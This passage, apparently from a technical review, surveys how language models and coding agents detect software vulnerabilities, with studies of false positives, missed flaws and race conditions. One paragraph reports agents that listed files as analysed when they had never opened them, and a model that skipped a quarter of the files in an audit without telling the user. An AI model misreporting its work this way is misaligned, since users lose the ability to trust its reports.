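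Kaniewski and colleagues also tested Vul-RAG under ideal conditions. They built its collection from the test functions, so a description of each flaw and its fix was always available to retrieve. On the PrimeVul functions in this test, the models got 51% of pairs right on average. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, got 73%, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, got 13%. Some models evidently have trouble applying the right information even when they have it.

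The next table compares what each system gave the model in addition to the function.

| System | Added information | Taken from the known fix? | Pair-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG, tested by Kaniewski and colleagues | past flaws | no | 22% (best model) |
| AEGIS, by Fang and colleagues | code from the same project | no | 28% |
| VulTriage, by Tang and colleagues | CWE entries, code structure and a summary | no | 34% |
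| CORRECT, by Li and colleagues | selected context, flaw type and marked lines | partly | 37% (best model) |
| Vul-RAG with ideal knowledge, tested by Kaniewski and colleagues | descriptions of the test flaws and fixes | yes | 51% (average) |
| Behavioural contract, by Wang and Huang | a rule written from the fix | yes | 64% |

The models and pairs differ, as does the scoring for CORRECT, so the order is only approximate. Still, the systems that scored above 50% had information that exists only after someone has found and fixed the flaw.

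### Answers other than yes or no

Risse and colleagues suggest letting a model decline to answer when the function alone is not enough to decide. This would keep lucky guesses from raising the scores, but under their strict standard a model would have to decline on almost every function, including all 151 vulnerable ones.

A more useful option, which they also propose, is for the model to state the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable. For the first version of `greet`, the model would answer that the code overflows if a caller passes a name of 24 characters or more. A person or another program could then check whether any caller lets an outsider supply such a name. A test could score the stated condition and the check separately to show whether the model had misread the function or had lacked information about the rest of the program.

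## Where false positives come from

Missing context and wrong labels explain some false positives, but models also produce them when they can search the whole project and the label is right. In these cases the model has misread the code. It may mistake a harmless operation for a dangerous one, miss that another function cleans up, overlook a check, or warn about a path the program can never take.

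In the largest count of false positives, Li and colleagues ran agents and other tools on 24 live projects and sorted 5,896 false alarms into eight causes. Several examples below are theirs, with the code shortened.

### A harmless operation taken for a dangerous one

Many detection tools look for a route through the program from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, an operation that can do damage when it receives bad data. Running a system command is a typical sink. If the supposed sink is harmless, the alarm is false no matter how carefully the tool traces the route.

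```java
Map<String, String> settings = new HashMap<>();
settings.put("theme", request.getParameter("theme"));
```

Storing a word from a web request in an in-memory table does no damage by itself. But IRIS, a vulnerability detector for Java, uses a language model to decide which methods in a project are sinks (places where untrusted data can do harm), and the model wrongly included `Map.put`, which stores a value in a table. IRIS passes its list to the static analyser CodeQL, which searches for paths to every sink on it, so one wrong entry can produce false alarms throughout a project.

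A misleading name can also cause a false positive. In C++, `new` is the keyword that allocates memory, but in C it can be a variable name.

```c
struct item *new = &table[i];
new->used = 1;
```

In one alarm that Li and colleagues examined, a model mistook a variable called `new` for a pointer to freshly allocated memory and warned that it might be null. The model kept this interpretation throughout its analysis of the path.

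Encryption code offers many chances for this kind of error because the same operation can be safe for one purpose and unsafe for another. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Explorng Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, tested five models on Java programs that use encryption functions, some of them incorrectly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both misread code like this:

```java
String DEFAULT_CRYPTO = "RC4";
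KeyGenerator keyGen = KeyGenerator.getInstance(DEFAULT_CRYPTO);
SecretKey key = keyGen.generateKey();
```

They warned that a developer had written a secret key into the program, but "RC4" is the name of an encryption method. The correct warning would have been that RC4 is outdated.

Some false positives came from mistaken beliefs about encryption functions. All five models claimed that Java's `KeyGenerator` uses weak random numbers by default, which is false, and four called the widely used AES-128 cipher insecure because of its key length. Such beliefs caused 96 false alarms, or 41% of those that remained under the study's best settings. A majority vote among the models would not have removed either of these two errors. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may have better knowledge.

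GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes because it analysed more than GPT-3.5 did. Given a method that used the obsolete hash function MD2, GPT-3.5 flagged only MD2. GPT-4 assumed the method hashed passwords and warned about a missing salt, the random data that protects stored passwords, although the code had nothing to do with passwords. Even when the prompt listed the types of misuse to look for, GPT-4's precision was 0.65 and GPT-3.5's was 0.75 before the models reviewed their own answers.

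### Cleanup in the calling function

In the next example, Claude Code reported a memory leak (memory that a program has stopped using but never releases) in the Linux kernel.

```c
int create_cache(struct zs_pool *pool) {
    pool->handle_cachep = kmem_cache_create(/* ... */);
    pool->zspage_cachep = kmem_cache_create(/* ... */);
    if (!pool->zspage_cachep)
        return 1;            /* handle_cachep is still allocated */
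    return 0;
}

struct zs_pool *zs_create_pool(/* ... */) {
    /* ... */
    if (create_cache(pool))
        goto err;
    /* ... */
    return pool;
err:
    zs_destroy_pool(pool);   /* releases handle_cachep */
    return NULL;
}
```

If the second allocation fails, `create_cache` returns without releasing the first. Its caller, `zs_create_pool`, then detects the failure, jumps to its error-handling code and calls `zs_destroy_pool`, which releases the memory. The code looks like a leak only when `create_cache` is read alone.

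Claude Code could have opened the calling function, unlike a model in a test that shows it only one function. C has no general rule about which function must release memory. A model judging a possible leak therefore has to check every function that might be responsible, and it can easily stop one function too early.

### An overlooked check

Some alarms trace a real route to a truly dangerous operation but ignore the code that makes it safe. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) gives an example from Fuseki, a database server. A web request names a dataset, and the server deletes the matching directory. In outline, the code works like this:

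```java
String name = datasetName(request);
if (!registry.isRegistered(name))
    return notFound();
Path dir = databaseRoot.resolve(name);
if (!Files.exists(dir) || Files.isSymbolicLink(dir))
    return notFound();
deleteDirectory(dir);
```

CodeQL, which contains no language model, warned that an attacker could choose which directory the server deletes. But the server deletes a directory only if the dataset's name is already in its register, the directory lies under the database folder, and the directory isn't a symbolic link, which could point somewhere else. CodeQL's rules probably don't count a lookup in this project's register as a safety check.

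Language models often fail to recognise checks, cleanup or initialisation that make code safe, even though they could do so by reading the code. These oversights account for 19 of Claude Code's 103 false alarms on the live projects and 3 of Codex's 9. They also account for more than 15% of false alarms in seven of the 12 combinations of tool and language model that Li and colleagues ran.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), a study of models given further training on vulnerability data, describes false positives in which a model reported a missing check that was implicit, done by another function, or unnecessary. It attributes most false positives to misread control flow (the order in which a program's steps run) and to invented behaviour of library functions. A language model sorted the errors, so these are patterns in the written explanations, not observations of how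 the models reason.

Static analysers also produce false positives. In the multimedia project GPAC, CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers. According to Li and colleagues, 4,827 of them arose because the developers left out null checks on project functions that never return null when used as intended.

### Paths that can never run

A model can also read every line correctly and still warn about something that cannot happen. Three situations are easy to confuse, and a reviewer needs different evidence for each.

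**Code that never runs.** In C, a developer can switch off part of a file:

```c
#if 0
    strcpy(buf, name);
#endif
```

The middle line cannot overflow anything because the compiler drops it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) calls reliance on such a line "Dead Code Reliance". The term also covers blocks behind a condition that is always false and loops that can never start. The evidence that a line is dead is usually close to it, so a careful reader can check quickly.

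A function that nothing calls is harder to judge because the evidence is in the rest of the project. Searching for the function's name may not find every caller, since the program may call it through a pointer, or a library may offer it to outside programs. A warning about an unused function has some value because the flaw becomes exploitable once someone adds a call. Until then, a "vulnerable" verdict is a false positive.

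Other code, such as tests, examples and setup scripts, does run, but attackers can't reach it. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* lists these as separate reasons for false alarms. Xia and colleagues ran GPT-4 on popular GitHub projects, and they and the projects' developers rejected 13 of its alarms. Two of the 13 concerned test environments, and seven concerned outdated algorithms that were acceptable for their purpose.

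**Branches that exclude each other.** The text editor Vim has separate code for different operating systems. Two of its files define a function with the same name:

```c
/* gui_haiku.cc: used only when building for Haiku */
void gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(scrollbar_T *sb) { /* ... */ }

/* gui_w32.c: used only when building for Windows */
void gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(scrollbar_T *sb) { /* ... */ }

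/* window.c */
gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(&bars[0]);
gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar(&bars[1]);
```

A model analysing Vim's `window.c` decided that the first call went to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version. No copy of Vim contains both, so the sequence it analysed cannot occur. Searching for callers would not reveal the error, because each function does run on its own system. An agent that searches a project by name will find both definitions, but the missing information is in the build instructions, which determine which files go into each version of the program.

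**Values replaced before use.** Xia and colleagues found a related error in CryptoAPI-Bench, a set of small Java test programs. *LLMs Misunderstanding Categories*, a companion page to their paper, calls it CryptoBench. One family of cases introduces an insecure operation and then replaces it with a secure one. A minimal version of the pattern would be:

```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("DES");
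cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
```

The first line selects DES, an obsolete cipher, but the second replaces it with AES before the program encrypts anything, so DES is never used. All five models raised false alarms on these cases. GPT and Gemini models sometimes identified the replacement but still recommended deleting the insecure operation. Deleting it would tidy the code, but leaving it in doesn't make the program vulnerable.

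Following impossible paths made up 63% of the false alarms that Xia and colleagues attributed to misreading code, or about 35% of all remaining false alarms. The share is high partly because the benchmark contains a family of programs with such paths. On the live projects, 11% of false alarms involved an impossible order of steps or an impossible combination of conditions and values. The figure is 22% (410 of 1,888) for the four conventional static analysers alone, so language models are not the only tools that make this error.

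### How common each cause is

The next table shows the full classification by Li and colleagues. The middle column excludes IRIS running on the older model GPT-4, which produced 1,870 of the 5,896 false alarms.

| Cause | All tools | Without IRIS on GPT-4 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless operation or value judged dangerous | 3,734 (63%) | 2,094 (52%) | 43 (42%) |
| Context in other functions not followed | 861 (15%) | 765 (19%) | 20 (19%) |
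| Check, cleanup or initialisation overlooked | 543 (9%) | 463 (12%) | 19 (18%) |
| Impossible order of steps | 401 (7%) | 365 (9%) | 15 (15%) |
| Impossible combination of conditions or values | 247 (4%) | 243 (6%) | 3 (3%) |
| Types or data structures ignored | 76 (1%) | 66 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Language feature misunderstood | 30 (1%) | 29 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Instructions or definition of the flaw ignored | 4 (under 1%) | 1 (under 1%) | 0 |
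| Total | 5,896 | 4,026 | 103 |

The 63% figure depends heavily on IRIS. When IRIS used GPT-4, 88% of its false alarms came from a misjudged operation, as one would expect from a tool that turns each wrong sink into many alarms. With GPT-5.4, its false alarms in the sample fell from 1,870 to 211, and the share from misjudged operations fell to 55%. The pooled figures also include the 1,888 alarms from static analysers, which use no language model.

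Claude Code's column is a better guide than the pooled figures to how a model goes wrong when it reads the code and decides for itself. Misjudged operations are still the most common cause, but overlooked checks and impossible orders of steps are each twice as common as in the pooled figures. The column covers a single run of one agent on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codex raised only nine false alarms, too few for a useful breakdown.

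Li and colleagues' method of assigning causes also favours the largest category, misjudged operations. They gave each alarm only one cause, checking in order whether the tool had misjudged an operation, failed to follow the program's flow correctly, misunderstood the code's meaning, or ignored its instructions. An alarm that involved both a misjudged operation and an overlooked check therefore counts only as a misjudged operation.

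This order makes sense because a missed check doesn't matter if the operation is harmless. As a result, the 63% covers every alarm with a misjudged operation, but the 9% covers only overlooked checks in alarms with no earlier error. Nobody knows how many of the 3,734 alarms also involved an overlooked check, so 9% is a minimum for overlooked checks.

*Beyond True or False* (2026) examined 4,560 model answers about vulnerabilities, found flawed reasoning in 2,846, and reports that the errors often occurred in combination. GPT-5 did the large-scale sorting of errors into 12 types, which cover missed vulnerabilities as well as false alarms.

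For the live projects, two researchers spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 alarms and derived the categories from them. Codex then labelled the rest, which made up most of the alarms. People checked 425 of its labels and agreed with 88%. Most of the errors were in alarms with several causes, where Codex did not consistently apply the rule for choosing the main one. The boundaries between categories are therefore less certain than the totals suggest, but label errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 3,734 and 861.

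Other studies use different categories but agree that models seldom make up a flaw. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether a program had a stated property, such as freedom from overflow. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the 148 false alarms, attributing 49% to faulty reasoning, 26% to excessive caution about technically safe operations, and only 5% to fabricated bugs. Most false alarms therefore start from something actually in the code, which is why they can sound convincing.

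### Why models still flag repaired code

A model that still reports the old flaw after a repair has either failed to notice the fix or decided that it doesn't work.

Li and colleagues, who built the CORRECT evaluation, read the explanations of two models to find out what caused false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 answers without extended reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length first. They looked at repaired functions that only one of the two models had wrongly flagged as vulnerable.

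| What went wrong | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation never mentioned the fix | 6 | 2 |
| Judged the fix insufficient with almost no analysis | 2 | 0 |
| Judged the fix insufficient after an error in reasoning | 8 | 13 |
| Judged the fix insufficient after first reaching the right answer | 0 | 6 |
| Total false alarms | 16 | 21 |

The repaired `greet` function, which returns early if the name has 24 characters or more, shows how these errors differ. A model that misses the fix would repeat that `strcpy` can overflow the buffer. A model that reasons incorrectly might mention the length check but claim that it lets through a name of exactly 24 characters, leaving no room for the final zero. The check in fact rejects such a name. A model could also work this out correctly, then keep reasoning and end up with the wrong verdict. DeepSeek-R1 did something similar in six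 cases.

Li and colleagues conclude that models usually detect the fix but misjudge it. The table is consistent with this, but the numbers are small. DeepSeek-R1 didn't mention the fix in 2 of 21 false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3 didn't in 6 of 16. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 18. The sample also excludes all false alarms that both models raised, which may have different causes.

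CORRECT's design further limits the result because its hints make a fix easier to notice and its scoring ignores most alarms about other issues. The table therefore can't show how often a model stops reporting the fixed vulnerability but reports a different one.

A few reports of vulnerabilities in repaired code are reasonable. *Beyond True or False* found 14 cases in which a model called a repaired function vulnerable but reasoned soundly, for example by pointing to a different concern, and left them out of its classification of errors.

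### Project style, function length and added checks

Some classifiers return a score with no explanation, so researchers have to infer the causes of errors from how the scores behave. Zhao and colleagues did this for Jev, the commercial model that flagged more than half of the safe functions in their test, and for versions of a small Qwen model that they fine-tuned.

Project style caused many false positives in one of the fine-tuned versions. Its training data combined a set of vulnerable and safe functions with 3,357 functions from public vulnerability archives, all vulnerable, so the model could lower its training error by learning to recognize code from the archives. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on 1,924 unchanged functions from the same archives, which they treated as safe, it flagged 94%. After they added repaired versions and other safe functions from the same files to the training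 data, and changed how the model learned from them, it flagged 41.5%. This problem mainly affects models fine-tuned on such data.

Function length is a simpler cue. Zhao and colleagues measured how often each method scores a random vulnerable function above a random safe one, so guessing gets 50%. Ranking functions by length alone gets 69%, better than the untrained Qwen model's 64%. Jev gets 74%, and 71% when they compare only functions of similar length, so length accounts for a small part of its performance. Longer functions have more room for flaws, so length is a somewhat useful cue, but a classifier that relies on it will flag long functions that are safe.

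Length is also misleading for repairs, since most fixes add code. In the test's 271 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, Jev scored the vulnerable version higher in 112, the repaired version higher in 108, and both the same in 51. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to fixes changing a few lines and leaving the risky operations around them in place, so both versions still look dangerous.

Some models tended to rate the repaired code as more likely to be vulnerable than the original. The Qwen model did so in 60.5% of pairs before fine-tuning, and in 67.2% after fine-tuning only on the mixed set of vulnerable and safe functions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training may teach a model to treat added safety checks as signs of danger. Bounds checks and tests for null pointers are common in code that handles memory, which is also where many vulnerabilities occur. If so, the three lines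 that make `greet` safe could raise its score.

They offer this only as a likely reason and did not test it by adding or removing checks. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern persisted in the 51 pairs where the repair did not make the function longer. Training can also weaken the effect. A version trained to rank each vulnerable function above its repaired copy, without the other safe functions from the same file, ranked 55.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 32.8% for the version trained without such comparisons.

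## Where false negatives come from

Researchers can study false alarms by reading the model's reports, but a missed flaw produces no report. To study misses, they have to test the model on flaws that are already known.

Recall on known vulnerabilities reflects only part of what a model misses. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosed and fixed flaws may differ from those still undiscovered. If the undiscovered ones are harder to spot, recall on real code is lower than tests suggest. Lists of known flaws are also incomplete. *Revelio* (2026) reports that its detection system, also called Revelio, found 175 vulnerabilities in a test on 100 known ones, so at least 75 were not on the list.

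### Recall on 265 known vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues, who ran agents on 24 live projects, also tested them with the same models on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. An agent got credit for a flaw if it reported the vulnerable place in the code. Any other report involving a file with a known flaw counted as a false alarm, even if it described a second real flaw, so the true precision is probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

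| Tool | Recall, C/C++ | Precision, C/C++ | Recall, Java | Precision, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% (66 of 110) | 40% | 64% (99 of 155) | 52% |
| Claude Code | 59% (65 of 110) | 27% | 82% (127 of 155) | 33% |
| CodeQL | 14% (15 of 110) | 1% | 14% (22 of 155) | 10% |

Both agents found far more flaws than CodeQL, the rule-based analyser, but they still missed about four in ten of those in C and C++. Claude Code found more of the Java flaws than Codex did, but it also made about twice as many reports (382 against 192). Each agent ran once, so small differences could be due to chance. The flaws were public, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training, but Li and colleagues found no sign in the session logs that the agents relied on such descriptions. The test leaves out timing-dependent bugs.

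### Unrecognised functions and unexamined code

Finding a memory leak requires knowing which functions allocate memory and which release it. C has standard functions for this, `malloc` and `free`, but large projects often write their own. If an agent doesn't realise that a project's function allocates memory, it has no reason to check whether the program releases that memory. An agent may also recognise the function but never look at the place where the program misuses it. According to Li and colleagues, these two causes account for 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++ and 40 of Claude Code's 45.

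One of the flaws involves `nlmsg_new`, a Linux kernel function that allocates memory for a message. In outline, the code works like this:

```c
msg = nlmsg_new(/* ... */);    /* allocates memory */
/* ... */
if (condition)
    return;                    /* msg is never released */
```

The leak is easy to see in four lines, but the file has more than 17,000. Both agents opened it and ran text searches for functions that might matter, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as allocating memory. Li and colleagues think the file's size and complexity are the likely reason. The function's name may also have contributed, since a search for "alloc" would not match it.

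Claude Code missed another leak in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, in the file that handles Photoshop images:

```c
compressed_pixels = /* allocate a buffer */;    /* line 2770 */
/* ... */
if (condition)
    return 0;                                   /* line 2785 */
/* ... */
/* release compressed_pixels */                 /* line 2831 */
```

Claude Code judged the code safe because of the release at line 2831, but the function never reaches that release if it returns at line 2785. In the `create_cache` false alarm, Claude Code made the opposite mistake and overlooked a release that does run. In this miss, the agent had seen the relevant lines but got the order of events wrong, so the example seems closer to the few remaining misses, several of which Li and colleagues attribute to complicated control flow.

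Users can't always tell from an agent's report which code it examined. In 10 of the 47 audits in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), the final report listed files as analysed that the agent had neither opened nor searched. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which GPT-5.6-terra never opened 25 of 100 files and didn't tell the user. The model also missed two of the four defects the researchers had planted, although all four were in files it had read in full.

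### Supplying the project's allocation functions

Li and colleagues repeated the memory-leak part of the test, which has 50 flaws, to see how much the unrecognised functions mattered. This time they told each tool which of the project's functions allocate and release memory, and changed nothing else.

| Tool | Recall without the functions | Recall with the functions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68% (34 of 50) | 90% (45 of 50) |
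| Claude Code | 80% (40 of 50) | 96% (48 of 50) |
| CodeQL | 6% (3 of 50) | 56% (28 of 50) |
| RepoAudit, a specialised detector, on GPT-5.4 | 0% (0 of 50) | 48% (24 of 50) |

Codex's misses fell from 16 to 5 and Claude Code's from 10 to 2, which is strong evidence that missing knowledge about the project caused most of the misses. The list also gives an agent names to search for, so part of the gain may come from the agent examining more of the code. Li and colleagues report only recall for this experiment, so the extra detections may have come with extra false alarms. It is unclear whether the gain would be the same for other kinds of flaw.

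CodeQL still missed 22 leaks because its built-in rules mostly follow memory held in a function's local variables. These rules often fail when the program stores the memory in a larger data structure.

A language model can do much of the work of compiling the list of functions. *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (2026) describes MemHint, in which a model picks out a project's own memory functions and a theorem prover then discards those whose allocation or release can never run. The resulting list contained no errors on 1,532 functions that people had labelled.

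A model that sees only one function is worse off than these agents because it can't search the project and has to guess from the name whether `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. The experiment suggests that it would be worth stating that fact in the prompt. Unexamined code is less of a problem here because someone has already chosen the function, but the deciding fact may be in code the model can't see.

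Giving a model more code is less clearly useful than telling it what a function does. In the test by Lira and colleagues of only vulnerable functions, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 98% of them with or without the surrounding functions. The share GPT-5 Mini flagged fell from 88% to 77% when the researchers added the code that calls each function.

More searching doesn't guarantee better results. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) gave agents a function from PrimeVul and access to its project, and asked them to list the statements an attacker could exploit. Claude Opus 5.5 used about two searches or file reads per function and listed a truly exploitable statement in 77% of 200 vulnerable functions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, a much smaller model, used about 35 per function and listed one in 56%.

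### The right place but the wrong diagnosis

When an agent starts in the right place, most of its misses have a different cause. Yang and colleagues gave eight models the code changes that had introduced 265 real vulnerabilities (not the same 265) in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models worked as agents that could read the rest of each project, and they got credit only if they explained the actual cause. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6.

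In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. All eight agents reported a problem in that file. Four reported that the program never released the memory, which is nearly the opposite of the real flaw, and the three OpenAI models reported a logic error.

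A test that scores only a yes-or-no verdict would count a vulnerable function as detected even if the model flagged it for the wrong reason and missed the actual flaw. *DREA* (2026) shows that if a model flags 80 of 100 vulnerable functions but only 45% of its explanations are correct, it has found only 36 flaws.

CORRECT, the evaluation that supplies context and hints, also counts a wrong diagnosis as a miss. The best models it tested had a recall of only about 0.5, well below their precision, and Li and colleagues, who built it, conclude that future work should focus on recall. Because the models were given hints, these misses can't come from code they didn't examine, and few can come from functions they didn't recognise.

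The models tested in CORRECT date from early 2025 or before, and the best current ones do better. Pinzger and colleagues had a second agent check each statement on the first agent's list. Without CORRECT's hints, the system using Claude Opus 5.5 at a high effort setting confirmed an exploitable statement and explained it correctly in 73% of the vulnerable functions. It also confirmed a supposed flaw in 54% of the repaired functions. The other three models found between 26% and 57% of the flaws.

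### Larger files

In the test of 265 known vulnerabilities, the flaws each agent missed tended to be in larger files than the ones it found, in Java as well as in C and C++. IRIS and INFERROI, two specialised detectors that first condense the code with conventional program analysis, did not show this pattern.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models on vulnerabilities discovered by AI, also found that models had more difficulty finding flaws in larger source code (correlation −0.47). Individual models found 16% to 62% of the vulnerabilities in C code and 71% to 100% of those in JavaScript. Large C programs are also complicated, so complexity may explain part of the link with size.

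Language models miss more vulnerabilities in code review when the flaw involves more files. In Yang and colleagues' test, average recall fell from about 70% when the cause lay in one file to under 40% when it was spread over five or more. The size of the code change made little difference.

### Longer reasoning

CORRECT also tested whether more reasoning would help. Whenever a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights was about to finish, the word "Wait" was added to make it continue. Accuracy rose by at most 0.03, at about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and then declined. Recall fell by about 10% because the model became more reluctant to call code vulnerable. When the model instead answered three, five or eight times independently and its answers were combined, recall held steady or rose.

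Newer results on reasoning length suggest the opposite. Pinzger and colleagues varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On a sample of 49 vulnerable functions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 confirmed a truly exploitable statement in 36 at the higher setting and 22 at medium. On all 200 functions, Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 66% to 73%, while its rate of alarms on repaired functions rose only from 52% to 54%. The higher setting cost 3.5 times as much. Qwen 3.8 found almost the same number with and without reasoning.

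The CORRECT result therefore doesn't seem to hold in general. It comes from one small model that the researchers forced to keep reasoning, and that model is probably quite different from one trained to use extra reasoning.

### Common and rare types of bug

CORRECT found that models did better on common categories of flaw than on rare ones. The highest F1 score any model reached was about 0.70 for mishandled resources, such as reading past the end of a buffer, and 0.71 for wrong calculations. It was 0.40 for incorrect comparisons and 0.48 for badly handled exceptional conditions.

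This evidence is weaker than it looks because F1 combines misses with false alarms, and the three least frequent categories had only 50 pairs of functions in total. The "rare" group also includes exceptional conditions, which make up 7.0% of the real-world data, while wrong calculations, in the "common" group, make up 5.8%.

Recall by type in the test of 265 known vulnerabilities gives a more direct view:

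| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (C/C++) | 50 | 68% | 80% |
| Null pointer use (C/C++) | 35 | 63% | 46% |
| Use of memory after its release (C/C++) | 25 | 40% | 36% |
| Resource never closed (Java) | 50 | 78% | 90% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (Java) | 49 | 76% | 90% |
| Script injected into a web page (Java) | 28 | 50% | 64% |
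| Injected program code (Java) | 17 | 41% | 88% |
| Injected system command (Java) | 11 | 18% | 45% |

Use-after-free bugs, where a program uses memory after releasing it, were among the hardest for both agents to detect. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found the same on a different dataset. Claude Code's recall was 44% for use-after-free and 57% for buffer overflows, and Codex's was 32% and 54%. Finding a use-after-free bug requires connecting the release to the later use, and the two can be far apart in the program.

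Pinzger and colleagues' results partly support the pattern in CORRECT. Claude Opus 5.5 at the higher setting found 84% of the 75 out-of-bounds flaws, but no model found more than one of the five resource-management flaws or more than one of the six assertions that an attacker could trigger. Opus found five of the seven access-control flaws, while the other models found at most two. The resource-management result conflicts with the high recall for leaks in the table, but five flaws are too few to draw a conclusion from. The scoring may also contribute, because a leak is a missing release and there may be no single exploitable statement for a model to name.

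Models also tend to miss the same flaws. In Pinzger and colleagues' first stage, 28 of the 200 vulnerable functions were missed by every configuration. In Yang and colleagues' test, the four best agents together found 241 of the 265 flaws, and the other four found only one more.

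## Race conditions and other bugs that appear only at run time

Some flaws cause harm only under certain run-time conditions, such as when events happen in a particular order. Li and colleagues left timing-dependent bugs out of their test of 265 known vulnerabilities, so its recall figures don't cover them.

A program can run several sequences of instructions, called threads, side by side. The operating system can pause a thread after almost any step and let another one run, so the order of the steps can change each time the program runs. A race condition is a flaw that causes harm only in some of those orders.

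A data race is narrower than a race condition. *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) defines a data race as two or more threads accessing the same memory at the same time without enough synchronisation, with at least one of them writing to it. Threads usually synchronise with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

A program can have a race condition without a data race. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives the example of a stack, a list that threads add items to and remove items from. Every access to the list is atomic, meaning that no other thread can interfere halfway, so there is no data race. But if two threads call the function that adds an item at nearly the same moment, one item can overwrite the other. On an eight-core machine, the error often took more than a thousand runs to appear. Conversely, two threads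 that both write "done" to the same variable create a data race, but it rarely does any harm.

### The possible orders of events

In this example, two threads share a box that holds an item.

```c
void show(struct box *b) {      /* thread A */
    if (b->item != NULL)        /* check */
        print_item(b->item);    /* use */
}

void clear(struct box *b) {     /* thread B */
    free(b->item);              /* release */
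    b->item = NULL;             /* mark as gone */
}
```

If the two lines of `clear` count as a single step, the release, there are three possible orders.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| check, use, release | safe, because A has finished with the item |
| release, check, use | safe, because the check finds no item and A skips the use |
| **check, release, use** | **harmful, because A uses an item that no longer exists** |

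Another thread can run between the two lines of `clear`, so the steps of the two functions can run in six orders. Only two are safe, the ones in which one function finishes before the other starts. The number of orders grows quickly with the length of the code, and two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. If both functions hold the same lock from start to finish, only the two safe orders are possible.

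### What the verdict needs to know

Someone who sees only `show` would probably call it safe, since it checks the pointer before using it. Whether it is safe depends on the rest of the program. It matters whether two threads ever handle the same box, whether the callers of `show` and `clear` already hold a lock, and how long the item lives, since many programs count an object's users and release it only when the last one has finished. *CIR+CVN* (2026), a paper on checking concurrent programs, makes a similar point about static analysis, which must establish which operations touch the same resource and which locks protect it before it can analyze the order of events.

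Models can get these facts wrong even with tools to look them up. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* describes a flaw in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code, where the program can invalidate an object while a function still needs it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the code safe in all three runs, and so did the Codex and Claude Code agents when they ran on the same model. All nine answers gave essentially the same reason, that the object must still be valid once the function has released its lock. A lock controls which code may use an object at a given moment, but it doesn't necessarily keep the object in existence.

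*VULPO* (2025) reports a similar case in a keyboard driver. The function schedules work for later, and by the time that work runs, the object it needs may be gone. Several leading reasoning models called the function safe or named the wrong type of flaw. Each paper's example was chosen to demonstrate its own detection method, so the two cases don't show how common the mistake is.

### Tools that watch the program run

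A dynamic race detector such as ThreadSanitizer records memory accesses while the program runs and reports pairs that conflict. It tracks the actual threads and the locks they hold, so neither has to be inferred from the code, but it can detect races only in the executions it monitors.

Moine and colleagues ran ThreadSanitizer on 34 small programs with known races, 100 times each. It reported a race in 31 of them, although two of those races showed up in fewer than 5% of the runs. In one of the three programs it missed, the first thread finished its part before the second started.

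Static race detectors read code without running it, so they can consider orders of execution that have never occurred, but they can also report races on paths that cannot run. *Data Race Satisfiability on Array Elements* (Shim, Mahmud and Jannesari, 2025) gives an example in which the conflicting accesses happen only if 100 equals 10,000. Two static tools, LLOV and OpenRace, still reported a race. A language model that only reads code can likewise consider any order, but it has to work out which orders are possible.

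### Configuration and input size

Run-time conditions other than timing also matter. This loop is adapted from another example by Shim and colleagues, and its first line divides the iterations among several threads.

```c
#pragma omp parallel for
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    arr[i % 6 + 6 * i] = arr[2 * i];
```

When `i` is 2, the loop writes to element 14 of the array, and when `i` is 7, it reads element 14. This is a data race if `n` is 8 or more, but if `n` is smaller, `i` never reaches 7 and no two iterations conflict. If `n` is the size of an uploaded file, the correct verdict depends on how large a file the program accepts.

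The race also needs iterations 2 and 7 to run on different threads, which depends on a setting. Parallel programs often hand out iterations in chunks, and iterations in the same chunk run one after another. ThreadSanitizer missed another of the 34 races because the two conflicting iterations were always in the same chunk at the default chunk size. Moine and colleagues still count the program as faulty, on the reasonable ground that a performance setting should not decide whether a program is correct.

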